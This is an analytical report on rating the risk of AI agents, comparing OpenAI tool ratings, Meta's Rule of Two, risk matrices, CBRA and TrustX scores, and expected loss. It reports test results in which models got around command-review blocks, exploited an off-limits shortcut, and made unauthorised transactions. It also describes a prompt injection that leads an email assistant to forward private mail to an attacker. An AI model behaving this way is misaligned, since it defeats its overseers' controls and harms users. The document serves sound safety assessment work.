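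Clinton applies the questions to an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers when a live system fails. The agent read only internal logs and messages. It could post messages and create documents but couldn't edit or delete anything. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log entries appearing in a restricted channel. The security team's monitoring system recorded every action.

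In November 2025 the team replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and kept its tools, permissions and prompts the same. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before any engineer had arrived. It then asked another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton takes this as evidence that the controls worked. However, the original list of permitted actions had missed that the agent, which couldn't edit code itself, could ask another agent to do it. An assessor who answers the second question therefore needs to include what other agents will do on request.

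The answer to the first question can also mislead, so an assessor should answer the third even when the answer to the first is "nothing". Clinton writes that if an agent reads no untrusted content, the agent-specific risk is "near zero" and the company should move quickly. But a mistaken change by the access agent could cost $1 million even if the agent read only requests from employees. Clinton's own agent also read nothing untrusted, and it did something its designers hadn't expected.

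Clinton also recommends setting permissions for single actions. A company can let an agent draft emails but not send them, or search records but not delete them. To keep an agent from deleting the live database, the company can remove the delete action from its tools. This is less effective for agents with a browser or a command line, because they may be able to delete the database another way.

### OpenAI's ratings for tools

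In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, developers rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high. They consider factors such as whether the tool can write as well as read, whether its actions can be undone, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The rating then triggers a safeguard, such as pausing for an automated check before a high-risk action or handing over to a person. OpenAI gives no weights for the factors.

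OpenAI lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents, because it requires judgment and fixed rules handle it badly. OpenAI also lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that need human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. Both pieces of advice make sense if the developer rates large refunds separately from small ones. A single rating for the refund tool can't do this, because the agent uses the same tool to pay $5 and $500. The developer has to split the tool in two or set a threshold inside it.

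The August 2026 guide adds a measure called the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The refund agent can keep making $500 payments without approval, so its maximum completed effect is $1 million if nobody checks until the end of the month. It would be $50,000 if the payment system stopped at that amount each day and waited for a manager.

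OpenAI also distinguishes checks that advise from limits that software enforces. A second AI model may recommend that a person review a payment, but it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. By this standard, a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands is a useful extra check, but the access task would also need an enforced limit.

### When a computer-using agent must ask

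Some agents operate a computer as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. They can reach almost any website, so a developer can't rate a short list of tools. OpenAI has instead written rules about which actions need the user's confirmation.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an agent, released in January 2025, that refused high-risk tasks, asked before critical actions, and worked under active monitoring. OpenAI required a later version of Operator to get confirmation before finalising a transaction and to use a "Watch Mode" on high-risk sites such as email.

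OpenAI originally trained one confirmation policy into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a replacement that combines OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions with a policy that each developer can write for other actions. OpenAI can now change its rules without retraining the model. In OpenAI's test of confirmations, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations, so the change added flexibility without improving behaviour on that test.

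A harder test appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The models worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, though every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without the confirmation policy. The table shows how often the two strongest models caused unintended outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
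|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It made much less difference to Astra, which was already more careful. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, possibly because an agent can leak data in a step that looks ordinary, whereas a purchase gives it an obvious point at which to ask permission. The test was adversarial, so a company can't use 4.3% as the error rate for its own refunds.

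These rules work when the person who confirms an action is the one who would lose money if it were wrong. A shopper who uses an agent has a reason to check a purchase. In the refund task, the customer is the one talking to the agent and might confirm a refund they aren't entitled to, so the company, which would lose the money, has to confirm it instead.

The agent also has to accept it when a reviewer blocks a command. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent, Codex, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around a block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. Astra made no such attempts.

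### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A score for a single call can't show that two harmless abilities are dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this problem for one kind of danger, prompt injection. Meta lists three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change things or communicate externally.

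An agent may have at most two of these three properties in one session. If the work needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or checked by "another reliable means of validation". In Meta's example, a spam message could instruct an email assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only trusted senders, if it has no private data, or if a person checks each message before it goes out.

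| Task | Untrustworthy inputs | Sensitive data or systems | Changes or outside contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, the applications | Yes, applicants' data | No, only a list for the recruiter | Allowed |
| Refund | Yes, customers' messages | Yes, orders and payments | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Access | No, if only staff can make requests | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

Meta's rule therefore flags only the refund task, whereas only hiring is high-risk under the AI Act, and access has the highest CBRA score. The access agent passes because the rule concerns attackers, and Meta states that following it is not enough to protect against an agent's own errors or excessive privileges. The hiring agent passes even though an applicant could hide instructions in a CV to get a better ranking. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious result of prompt injection,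 but in hiring it could keep other applicants from getting an interview.

The rule takes only a few minutes to apply, and no one has to guess a probability. People can also use it to find ways to redesign a task. For example, the refund agent could work from a form with an order number and a list of reasons, so that it never reads text written by a customer.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

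AI developers also rate their models for dangerous capabilities, which is easy to confuse with rating a task. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

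A model's capability level depends on the most dangerous things it could do in any job, so it doesn't determine the rating of a particular task, which depends on the work, the permissions and the people affected. Astra is at the Critical level whatever job it does, but issuing refunds doesn't become a high-risk use merely because Astra does it.

Developers sometimes restrict a type of task because of what the model can do. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI at first limited Astra's use for advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow. A company might rate such work as low-risk because the agent would attack only copies of the company's own systems in an isolated laboratory, but it would still need OpenAI's permission.

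OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its own staff. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that they must now work on Astra and other cyber models in isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and that OpenAI paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra with tools for misaligned behaviour, so a shop that ran its refund agent on Astra would get this monitoring whatever rating it had given the task.

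A high capability level can also weaken a rating that relies on permissions. A $500 limit in the payment system caps the loss only if the agent can't break into that system. But a company shouldn't use the level to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave. In one OpenAI test, researchers gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left an off-limits shortcut in the surrounding test system. Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Astra, which has a higher capability level, never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

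### The refund task, action by action

The table below applies OpenAI's factors to the four steps of a refund. The ratings and safeguards are invented, and so is the assumption that a quarter of refunds exceed $200.

| Action | Calls per month | Main considerations | Rating | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2,000 | Read-only, but private data | Low | Only the customer's own orders |
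| Read the returns policy | 2,000 | Read-only, nothing private | Low | None |
| Pay $200 or less | 1,500 | Moves a little money | Medium | Software checks the payment |
| Pay more than $200 | 500 | Moves more money | High | Software checks, then a clerk approves |
| Write to the customer | 2,000 | Nobody can recall the message | Medium | Fixed template |

The clerk sees 500 of the 8,000 calls, or about 6%. If those payments account for half the expected loss, the approvals save an average of $2.40 each when the clerk catches 80% of errors, but only about 41 cents each when the clerk catches 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's comparison did. A refund is probably easier to judge than a computer command, but if 99 out of 100 refunds are correct, a clerk could easily get into the habit of approving them all.

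The software check may therefore be more valuable than the clerk's review. It can confirm that the order exists, the refund is no larger than the price, and the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. It checks every payment the same way. It might also count as the validation Meta requires, since a customer who tricked the agent still couldn't send money to a stranger's account. It wouldn't catch a refund that breaks the returns policy, such as one for an item the customer has worn for a year.

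The limit on order lookups matters even though they are rated low risk, because an agent that could open any customer's order might reveal someone else's address in its reply. A clerk who approves only payments would never see that reply.

Rating single actions is less useful for the other two tasks. All 20 access changes a month would be high-risk, so the company would gain little from sorting them and could have an engineer approve every one. In the hiring task, an assessor who rated each call by what it can change would rate them all low-risk, including the call that ranks the best applicant 150th.

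## Whether tiers and scores track expected loss

To find out which task needs the most protection, a company has to compare whole tasks. The table shows the results for the three example tasks under five methods. Its CBRA levels use the cut-offs from the Delegation Risk Framework and Gamut.

| Task | Expected loss per month | Australian matrix | CBRA score | TrustX ARC | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
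| Hiring | $500 for the company, $20,500 with applicants' losses | High | 4 (low) | High | High-risk |
| Refund | $3,000 | Medium | 12 (medium) | High | Transparency duties |
| Access | $2,000 | Medium | 54 (high) | High | Normally minimal risk |

Much of the disagreement over hiring is about whose losses count. The Australian matrix and the AI Act include harm to applicants, so their ratings fit the larger of the two expected losses. The CBRA score is low because the agent can only write a list, and what the recruiter does with the list barely affects the score.

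The disagreement over access is about probability. The expected loss is modest because disaster is very unlikely, but the CBRA score depends only on the size of the loss. The AI Act's rating is based on neither likelihood nor size of loss, and TrustX ARC puts all three tasks in the same tier.

The AI Act ranks the tasks in the same order as their expected losses when losses to applicants are counted, but this is a coincidence. If disastrous access changes were ten times as likely, changing access would have a higher expected loss than issuing refunds, but the tasks' legal classes would stay the same.

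### Cox's case against risk matrices

Many people believe that the levels in a risk matrix reflect an underlying numerical order, according to the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). Cox examined the mathematics behind that belief in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

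*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox that compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak is rated medium risk because each spill counts as negligible, while the second is rated high because each spill counts as marginal or critical. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the higher-rated leak.

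The example assumes that damage grows in proportion to the amount of fuel spilled, which may be wrong if the ground can absorb an ounce at a time. It also depends on rating a single spill instead of a week's leakage. The refund task involves the same choice between rating one event and rating the total over a period.

The Australian matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order even when the assessor adds everything up correctly. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, from the 2024 pilot, gives each likelihood a percentage range: "rare" is below 5%, "unlikely" is 5–30%, "possible" is 31–60%, "likely" is 61–90% and "almost certain" is 91% or more. The consequence levels have no dollar amounts, so this example assumes that a moderate harm costs between $10,000 and $100,000 and a major one between $100,000 and $1 million.

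| Harm | Ratings | Level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of losing $800,000 | Unlikely, major | Medium | $200,000 |
| 95% chance of losing $20,000 | Almost certain, moderate | High | $19,000 |

An agency that dealt with high risks first would start with the smaller risk. The matrix can also put very different risks on the same level. If a severe harm costs $2 million, a 4% chance of it has an expected loss of $80,000, while a one-in-100,000 chance has an expected loss of $20. Both risks are "rare" and "severe", so both are medium.

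Redrawing the levels can't remove this fault entirely. A 10% chance of losing $100,000, a 50% chance of losing $20,000 and a certain loss of $10,000 all have the same expected loss, $10,000. On a chart of probability against loss, the points with this expected loss form a curve. Because the cells of a matrix have straight sides, the curve must cut through some of them, and each of those cells contains risks with expected losses both above and below $10,000.

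Risk matrices do worst when the frequent harms are mild and the rare ones severe. Krisper, citing Cox, warns that a matrix can then do worse than chance. For example, a grid might split probability at 50% and loss at $50,000, and call a risk low if it is below both lines, high if it is above both, and medium otherwise. A 40% chance of losing $35,000 is low, with an expected loss of $14,000. A 10% chance of losing $65,000 and a 65% chance of losing $10,000 are both medium, with expected losses of $6,500 each. The grid wrongly ranks both medium risks above the low one, whereas tossing a coin would get half of these comparisons right on average. Refund errors and access disasters also fit this pattern, since the errors are common and cheap and the disasters are rare and expensive.

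### How often a matrix gets the order wrong

Defenders of risk matrices generally don't dispute the mathematics. Talbot (2018) agrees that matrices have many limitations and can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands. But he argues that they help keep a workshop on track, focus decision-makers on the highest priorities, and promote discussion, which can matter more than the rating. In a reply to critics including Cox, Talbot adds that their findings are mainly valid within the scope of their studies, because a poorly defined matrix examined apart from its inputs doesn't reflect real use.

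This reply is partly right, because a counterexample proves that a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order, but not that it often does. The claim that matrices help discussion is a weaker defence, since workshop participants could also discuss a list of losses in dollars.

A rough test of the Australian matrix assigns each likelihood a value near the middle of its percentage band and assumes that each consequence level represents ten times the loss of the one below it. The matrix's 25 cells form 300 pairs. The cell with the larger expected loss has the higher risk level in 196 pairs, the same level in 98 and a lower level in only 6.

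However, 200 of those pairs can be ranked without a matrix, because one harm is at least as likely and at least as severe as the other. In the other 100 pairs, one harm is more likely and the other is more severe, as with refunds and access. The levels rank 39 of these pairs correctly, tie 55 and reverse 6.

On these assumptions, the matrix's main fault is that it often fails to rank one risk above another. It ranks risks in the wrong order less often than Cox's examples might suggest. However, the test favors the matrix because it assigns every "rare" harm a probability of about 2.5%, while a disastrous access change has a probability of about 0.2% a month and many serious failures will be rarer still. Smaller steps between the consequence levels would also change the counts.

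### Multiplying ratings

The CBRA score avoids many ties by multiplying four ratings, but Krisper explains that multiplication has no defined meaning for ordinal ratings because they give only an order. Temperature scales also support sums and differences, and scales such as weight or probability support ratios as well. Krisper points out that few people would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but multiplying seems plausible once the words become 3 and 2.

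One way to test a score is to change the numbers while keeping the order. The CBRA calls low, medium and high 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 10 and 100 would preserve the same order. For impact radius, they might even be more realistic, since a failure that reaches a whole company may affect a hundred times as many people as one that reaches a small team. With those numbers for impact radius alone, the scores change as follows:

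| Task | Score with impact radius as 1, 2, 3 | Score with impact radius as 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 20 |
| Refund | 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 12 | 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 12 |
| Access | 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 | 3 × 2 × 3 × 100 = 1,800 |

Hiring now ranks above refunds, although the ratings for both tasks are unchanged. No renumbering can put hiring above access, because access is rated higher on all four factors. A company can check any two tasks this way. If one is rated at least as high as the other on every factor, renumbering can't reverse their order. Otherwise, the order depends on the numbers chosen.

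Multiplication also gives a system with middling ratings on every factor a higher score than one with the same total but a mix of high and low ratings. For example, a system rated 3 for criticality and impact radius but 1 for autonomy and permissions scores 9, while one rated 2 on all four factors scores 16, though both sets of ratings add up to 8.

This matters for systems that only give advice. One of the Cloud Security Alliance's own examples of high-risk AI is a system that recommends treatments or doses to clinicians, who might trust it blindly. It would get 1 for autonomy, because it can't carry out its recommendations, and perhaps 2 for permissions, because it reads patients' records. Even with 3 each for criticality and impact radius, it would score only 18, which is medium under both available sets of cut-offs.

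The Delegation Risk Framework describes a four-point version that has the same fault, though the Cloud Security Alliance's paper doesn't confirm that version. It allows 256 combinations of ratings, of which 31 are low-risk, 105 medium and 120 high. A system with the highest criticality and impact radius but the lowest autonomy and permissions scores 16, which is medium. A system rated 2, 2, 3 and 3 scores 36, which is high, although none of its ratings is at the top of the scale.

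Multiplying ratings would make sense if each were proportional to a factor that multiplies the loss, such as the number of people affected. Adding them would make sense if each step on a scale stood for the same multiple, such as ten times as many people, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original amounts. Krisper describes a car safety method that adds ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, all on logarithmic scales. The CBRA describes what a 2 or a 3 looks like, but not how much more loss a 3 implies than a 2, so its level descriptions don't support either multiplying or adding.

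Krisper criticises an older engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, for the same kind of arithmetic. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 10 and multiply it by other factors, including a detection rating that can sharply lower the score when a failure is easy to detect. Krisper questions whether being detectable makes a hazard less severe. It doesn't, but detection lowers the expected loss if someone acts in time, as when a clerk stops a wrong refund. The main problem is that halving the detection rating halves the score but doesn't necessarily halve the expected loss.

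### Averages and maxima

Security specialists have a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. According to the Delegation Risk Framework, there is no standard way to combine the scores of several flaws, and researchers have proposed averages, maxima and products, among other methods. An average gives too little weight to a severe flaw, a maximum ignores the accumulation of medium ones, and a product assumes the flaws are independent.

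In the TrustX paper's sample scores, Liu and colleagues give a typical agent that calls outside tools an average of 2.08 and a typical physical agent, such as a self-driving car or a surgical robot, 1.92. The car has the highest score for autonomy, action authority, blast radius and irreversibility, but its low scores for system reach and data egress pull its average down. Ranking by averages would therefore treat the tool-calling agent as riskier than the car.

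TrustX ARC avoids this problem because its tiers depend on the highest score, and the average never changes the result. Taking the highest score also suits ordinal ratings better than multiplying them, because it only requires comparing them. Renumbering the levels as 1, 10 and 100 on every dimension would leave the tiers unchanged. However, the rule assumes that a 3 is equally serious on every dimension, so that long-term memory is as serious as the authority to execute payments.

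The drawback is that nearly every possible profile is high-risk. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 profiles, of which one is low-risk, 4,095 are medium and 527,345, or 99.2%, are high. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these profiles, and three of the paper's seven typical agents are medium. But a framework that scores more dimensions will still put more agents in the top tier, even if their expected losses are the same. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, independently of the others, it would have a 34% chance of being high-risk with four dimensions and a 72% chance with twelve.

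The highest score also doesn't show how many other scores are raised. An agent with a single 3 and eleven 1s is rated high-risk, while an agent with twelve 2s is rated medium. The second agent can change records in several systems, its actions are only partly reversible, and its failures can affect a whole department. The scores don't contain enough information to determine whether it is less dangerous than the first.

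Australia also uses a maximum. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), the highest rating for any kind of harm becomes the overall rating, and assessors are to choose the higher level when they are uncertain or disagree. Taking the maximum is easier to defend here because each rating already combines likelihood with consequence for one kind of harm, rather than treating a property such as memory as a harm. But it can still miss harms that add up. Eight medium harms with expected losses of $10,000 each total $80,000 and leave the task at medium, while a single harm with an expected loss of $19,000 can make a task high-risk.

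### When a tier only has to allocate safeguards

A defender of tiers could argue that they need not track expected loss closely, because they are meant for choosing safeguards rather than estimating losses. The strength of this argument depends on how an organisation uses its tiers.

The Australian tool uses its rating mainly to decide whether a proposed use needs a full assessment. If every risk is low, the assessing officer may recommend going ahead without one. If any risk is medium or higher, the officer must complete the full assessment, reduce the scope until the risk is low, or abandon the use. Errors in the matrix between medium and high therefore make no difference at this stage. Four of the six reversals in the test above do cross the line between low and medium, but they involve small sums. If an insignificant harm costs $100, the expected losses in those pairs are between about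 $75 and $250.

The Cloud Security Alliance claims more for its score, writing that the CBRA, applied consistently, lets leaders "compare unlike services" and "prioritize remediation". Both uses depend on the order of the scores, so a change in that order caused by renumbering is a real objection to the claim.

The loss prevented per review is sometimes a better basis for allocating safeguards than expected loss per month. Suppose a company can pay for a limited amount of human review, and a reviewer catches four out of five errors in either task. Each refund review prevents an average loss of $1.20. Access changes have a smaller total expected loss, but there are only 20 of them, so each review prevents an average of $80. The company should review every access change before it pays anyone to check ordinary refunds. The CBRA's order gives the better priority here, even though it doesn't match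 the monthly expected losses.

The company in this example can still use expected loss, but it has to apply it to the decision at hand, which is whether one more review is worth its cost. A tier can be a good substitute when it happens to follow the loss per action, as it does for access, but the company can't use a tier to work out that a review is worth $80.

Tiers also create sharp steps in cost. Krisper reports that in the car safety method, a borderline rating can move a product from the strictest class to the next one down, which halves the development effort. The risk is nearly the same on either side of the boundary. For an AI agent, a similar step might decide whether a company needs outside validation or only better monitoring. Expected loss would differ only slightly between such borderline cases, and the company could adjust its spending to match.

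### Losses in the worst months

A stronger objection is that expected loss hides rare disasters. Krisper, like Kaplan and Garrick, recommends drawing the whole curve of possible losses. A company can then compare the curve with the losses it is prepared to accept, although curves are awkward to rank.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, reduces the dangerous end of the curve to a single figure. It is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of months. The calculation starts from value-at-risk, written VaR, which is the loss that a company won't exceed with a given probability. If VaRᵤ is that loss for probability u, then

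CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaRᵤ du, with u running from α to 1.

For the worst 1% of months, α is 0.99. If α is 0, CVaR includes every month and equals the expected loss. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss, so a company that chooses a higher α gives more weight to disasters.

For the access task, the worst 1% is ten months out of 1,000. Two of those months cost $1 million and eight cost nothing, so the average loss across the ten is $200,000. The table gives the company's losses for all three tasks. A separate row shows the losses for refunds if there is also a 0.1% chance each month of a fault that loses the full $1 million.

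| Task | Expected loss | Average of the worst 1% of months | Average of the worst 0.1% of months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, independent errors | $3,000 | about $4,900 | about $5,500 |
| Refund, with a shared fault | $4,000 | about $104,000 | about $1,000,000 |
| Access | $2,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hiring, company's losses only | $500 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

If refund errors are independent, refunds have the largest expected loss but by far the smallest tail loss. Refund losses in a bad month are then not much higher than in an ordinary one, while access losses in a bad month could ruin a small company. Once the shared fault is included, access has the largest losses in the worst 1% of months, followed by refunds and then hiring, which is the same order as the CBRA's.

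The match makes the CBRA's ranking look more reasonable, since the framework is meant to rate the worst case rather than the average. But three invented tasks are weak evidence that the score works in general. In particular, the refund agent's rating of 1 for impact radius covers only one wrong payment, so the agent ranked second for a different reason, mainly its autonomy.

Value-at-risk by itself would be a poor substitute for CVaR. For the access task, the 99% value-at-risk is zero, because more than 99 months in 100 pass without a disaster. A company with ten such tasks would have an almost 2% chance of at least one disaster in a month, so its combined value-at-risk would be $1 million, even though the separate values add up to zero. The combined CVaR can never exceed the sum of the separate CVaRs, so a company that adds them up will at worst be too cautious.

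Using CVaR still requires estimating probabilities. If disastrous access changes are ten times as likely as the company thinks, the average of the worst 1% of months rises from $200,000 to $1 million. The average of the worst 0.1% stays at $1 million, so it is less sensitive to a mistaken estimate, but this also makes it less useful for choosing safeguards. An approval step that halved the chance of a disaster would reduce the expected loss by $1,000 a month but leave the average of the worst 0.1% unchanged.

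The weight that rare, large losses deserve depends on who bears them. A company with $500,000 in reserve could fail after one disastrous access change, so it has good reason to pay more than $2,000 a month to avoid the risk. A large bank could absorb the same loss, and if it ran hundreds of such tasks with independent failures, its yearly losses would be closer to the average. Expected loss may therefore be a good enough measure for the bank. A published tier can't reflect this difference unless it takes the organisation's finances into account.

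### Harm that savings should not offset

CVaR accounts for the disasters that averages hide, but it doesn't determine whose losses count or whether savings can make up for them. If the hiring agent saves the company $30,000 a month in recruiters' time, the saving exceeds the expected loss of $20,500. A simple comparison then favours delegation, even though the company keeps the savings and nearly all the losses fall on applicants, who get nothing in return.

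Under the AI Act, savings of this kind don't change a hiring system's class. Similarly, an Australian agency can't comply with anti-discrimination law by showing that its discrimination cost less than it saved. The Digital Transformation Agency reminds agencies that discriminating on grounds such as age, disability, race or sex is unlawful in areas including employment.

A total also doesn't show how a harm is distributed. Four wrongly ranked applicants a month cost $20,000 in the calculation, whether they are random applicants or always people over 50. The Digital Transformation Agency considers this difference when it describes levels of discrimination. It classes relatively isolated cases that affect a small number of people as minor, noticeable harm to certain groups as moderate, and major, tangible harm to multiple communities as major. If the harm is almost certain, moving from minor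 to moderate raises the risk from medium to high, even if the number of wrong rankings is the same.

These are good reasons not to treat rights violations as just another loss to subtract, but a company can still count losses. It could first rule out any system that disadvantages a protected group and then compare the remaining options by expected loss. It could also count wrongly ranked applicants separately so that savings don't cancel them out.

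A rule meant to protect applicants could harm them if nobody counts the wrong rankings. If the agent ranks 2% of applicants wrongly and human recruiters rank 3% wrongly, leaving the work to the recruiters would mean six wrong rankings a month instead of four. The company would still have to check whether the agent's errors fell mainly on one group. Neither the high-risk class under the AI Act nor the agent's low CBRA score would show which option treated more applicants fairly.

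## Whether assessors can supply reliable ratings

A score depends on the assessors' ratings. If one assessor rates the access agent's autonomy as 2 under the CBRA and another rates it as 3, the score rises from 54 to 81. An expected loss has the same weakness, because someone has to supply the probability. Assessors can also agree and all be wrong, which is harder to notice than a disagreement.

### Agreement between raters

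*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, tested how consistently people rate AI systems. The 361 participants, all in the United States, were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each read short descriptions of several systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit-scoring tool and software that finds icebergs in satellite images, and rated them under one of four frameworks. Three frameworks covered only autonomy and impact, while the fourth had nine dimensions, including the system's sector, data and tasks.

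Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the same level as the experts. The best of the three short frameworks met both standards for 44% of its ratings. The long one produced consistent ratings 51% of the time and accurate ones 48% of the time. Impact was much easier to rate than autonomy:

| Measure | Impact | Autonomy |
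|---|---|---|
| Systems with consistent and accurate ratings, best short framework | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Average share of a participant's ratings that matched the experts', same framework | 73% | 48% |
| Consistent ratings in a separate group of 11 US officials | 57% | 29% |

Participants' 48% accuracy on autonomy suggests that their agreement with each other was close to chance. If they had done equally well on every system and split their wrong answers evenly between the other two levels, two participants would have agreed on autonomy about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On impact, they would have agreed about 57% of the time. Actual agreement was probably somewhat higher because some systems were easier to rate than others.

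Participants did better when they had a summary table of the levels to consult, and when the autonomy levels described what the system does ("action", "decision" and "perception") instead of calling it high, medium or low. The labels may not explain all of the second improvement, because the framework that used the descriptive labels also had longer definitions and an extra level for no autonomy. TrustX ARC and the CBRA both describe what each score means, so their users should do better than people who see only "high" or "low".

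Even when most participants agreed on a rating, it wasn't always accurate. For a program that predicts harmful interactions between drugs, 76% of participants in one group chose medium autonomy, but the experts had chosen low. Another system scores the quality of face photographs for software developers, and 64% of participants thought it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suggests that public debate about facial recognition may have influenced them. The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard, since the experts disagreed about some systems.

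A company's own assessors would know the system and have more than a paragraph to read, whereas few of the participants knew much about AI, and they took less than 11 minutes on average for the whole survey. But the 11 officials matched the experts only slightly more often, 58% of the time against 52%, and they too were better at rating impact than autonomy. That group is too small to show how professionals would do. The study also didn't include agents built on language models, whose autonomy is probably harder to judge because it depends on how people use them.

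### Unclear cases under the AI Act

An early study suggests that a list of purposes can be hard to interpret, although checking a task against one should leave less to the assessor's judgement. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, classified 106 systems under drafts of the Act. It could not settle the class of 42 of them (40%), so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%.

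| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Possibly prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| IT and security | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten functions | 19 | 42 | 44 | 1 |

Assessors would therefore have had little trouble rating the hiring task, but more trouble with tasks like the access task. One difficulty was whether a system is a "safety component" if a backup would prevent harm when the system fails. Another was whether a company that looks for fraud because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police.

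These figures are now out of date. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* explains that the 2023 analysis left out the exemptions in Article 6(3), and that a lack of information about some systems contributed to the unclear classifications. The institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, classified 628 German startups under the final Act, using a language model and then legal experts to review the results. It could not conclusively classify 69 of them (11%), and it rated about a quarter of the rest as high-risk. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

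The drop from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the final Act is four times as clear, because the newer study gives each startup the class of its riskiest product, and one clearly high-risk product can hide doubts about the others. Both studies also measure how often one team couldn't decide, so neither shows how often two teams would confidently put the same system in different classes.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web tool that turns the Act's rules into a series of questions, and 78 employees of one large company used it to classify AI systems. Researchers observed the first 11. Ten of these later answered a questionnaire, and half of the ten felt confident using the tool without help. The other 67 employees worked alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about EU product laws, which requires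 knowing up to 20 pieces of legislation.

Some mistakes came from the tool's wording. When answering its questions about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it. Systems with many functions were also hard to classify, so general-purpose agents may be too. People used definitions and examples more than any other help. The Commission's draft guidelines, published after the test, provide many examples, though Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that the list isn't exhaustive.

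Because the participants brought their own systems, Schnitzer and colleagues could measure confidence and difficulty but not agreement. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If two assessors put 70 out of 100 tasks in the same tier, and chance alone would have produced 40 matches, kappa is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

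*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) used this measure on four people who sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, and the paper treats 0.61 as the threshold for substantial agreement. The raters agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements pointed to risks specific to AI, where they needed more expert judgement. These values can't be applied to ratings of agents because the raters were sorting legal requirements. A company could get its own figure with little work by having two people separately rate the same 30 tasks.

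### An agent with two possible tiers

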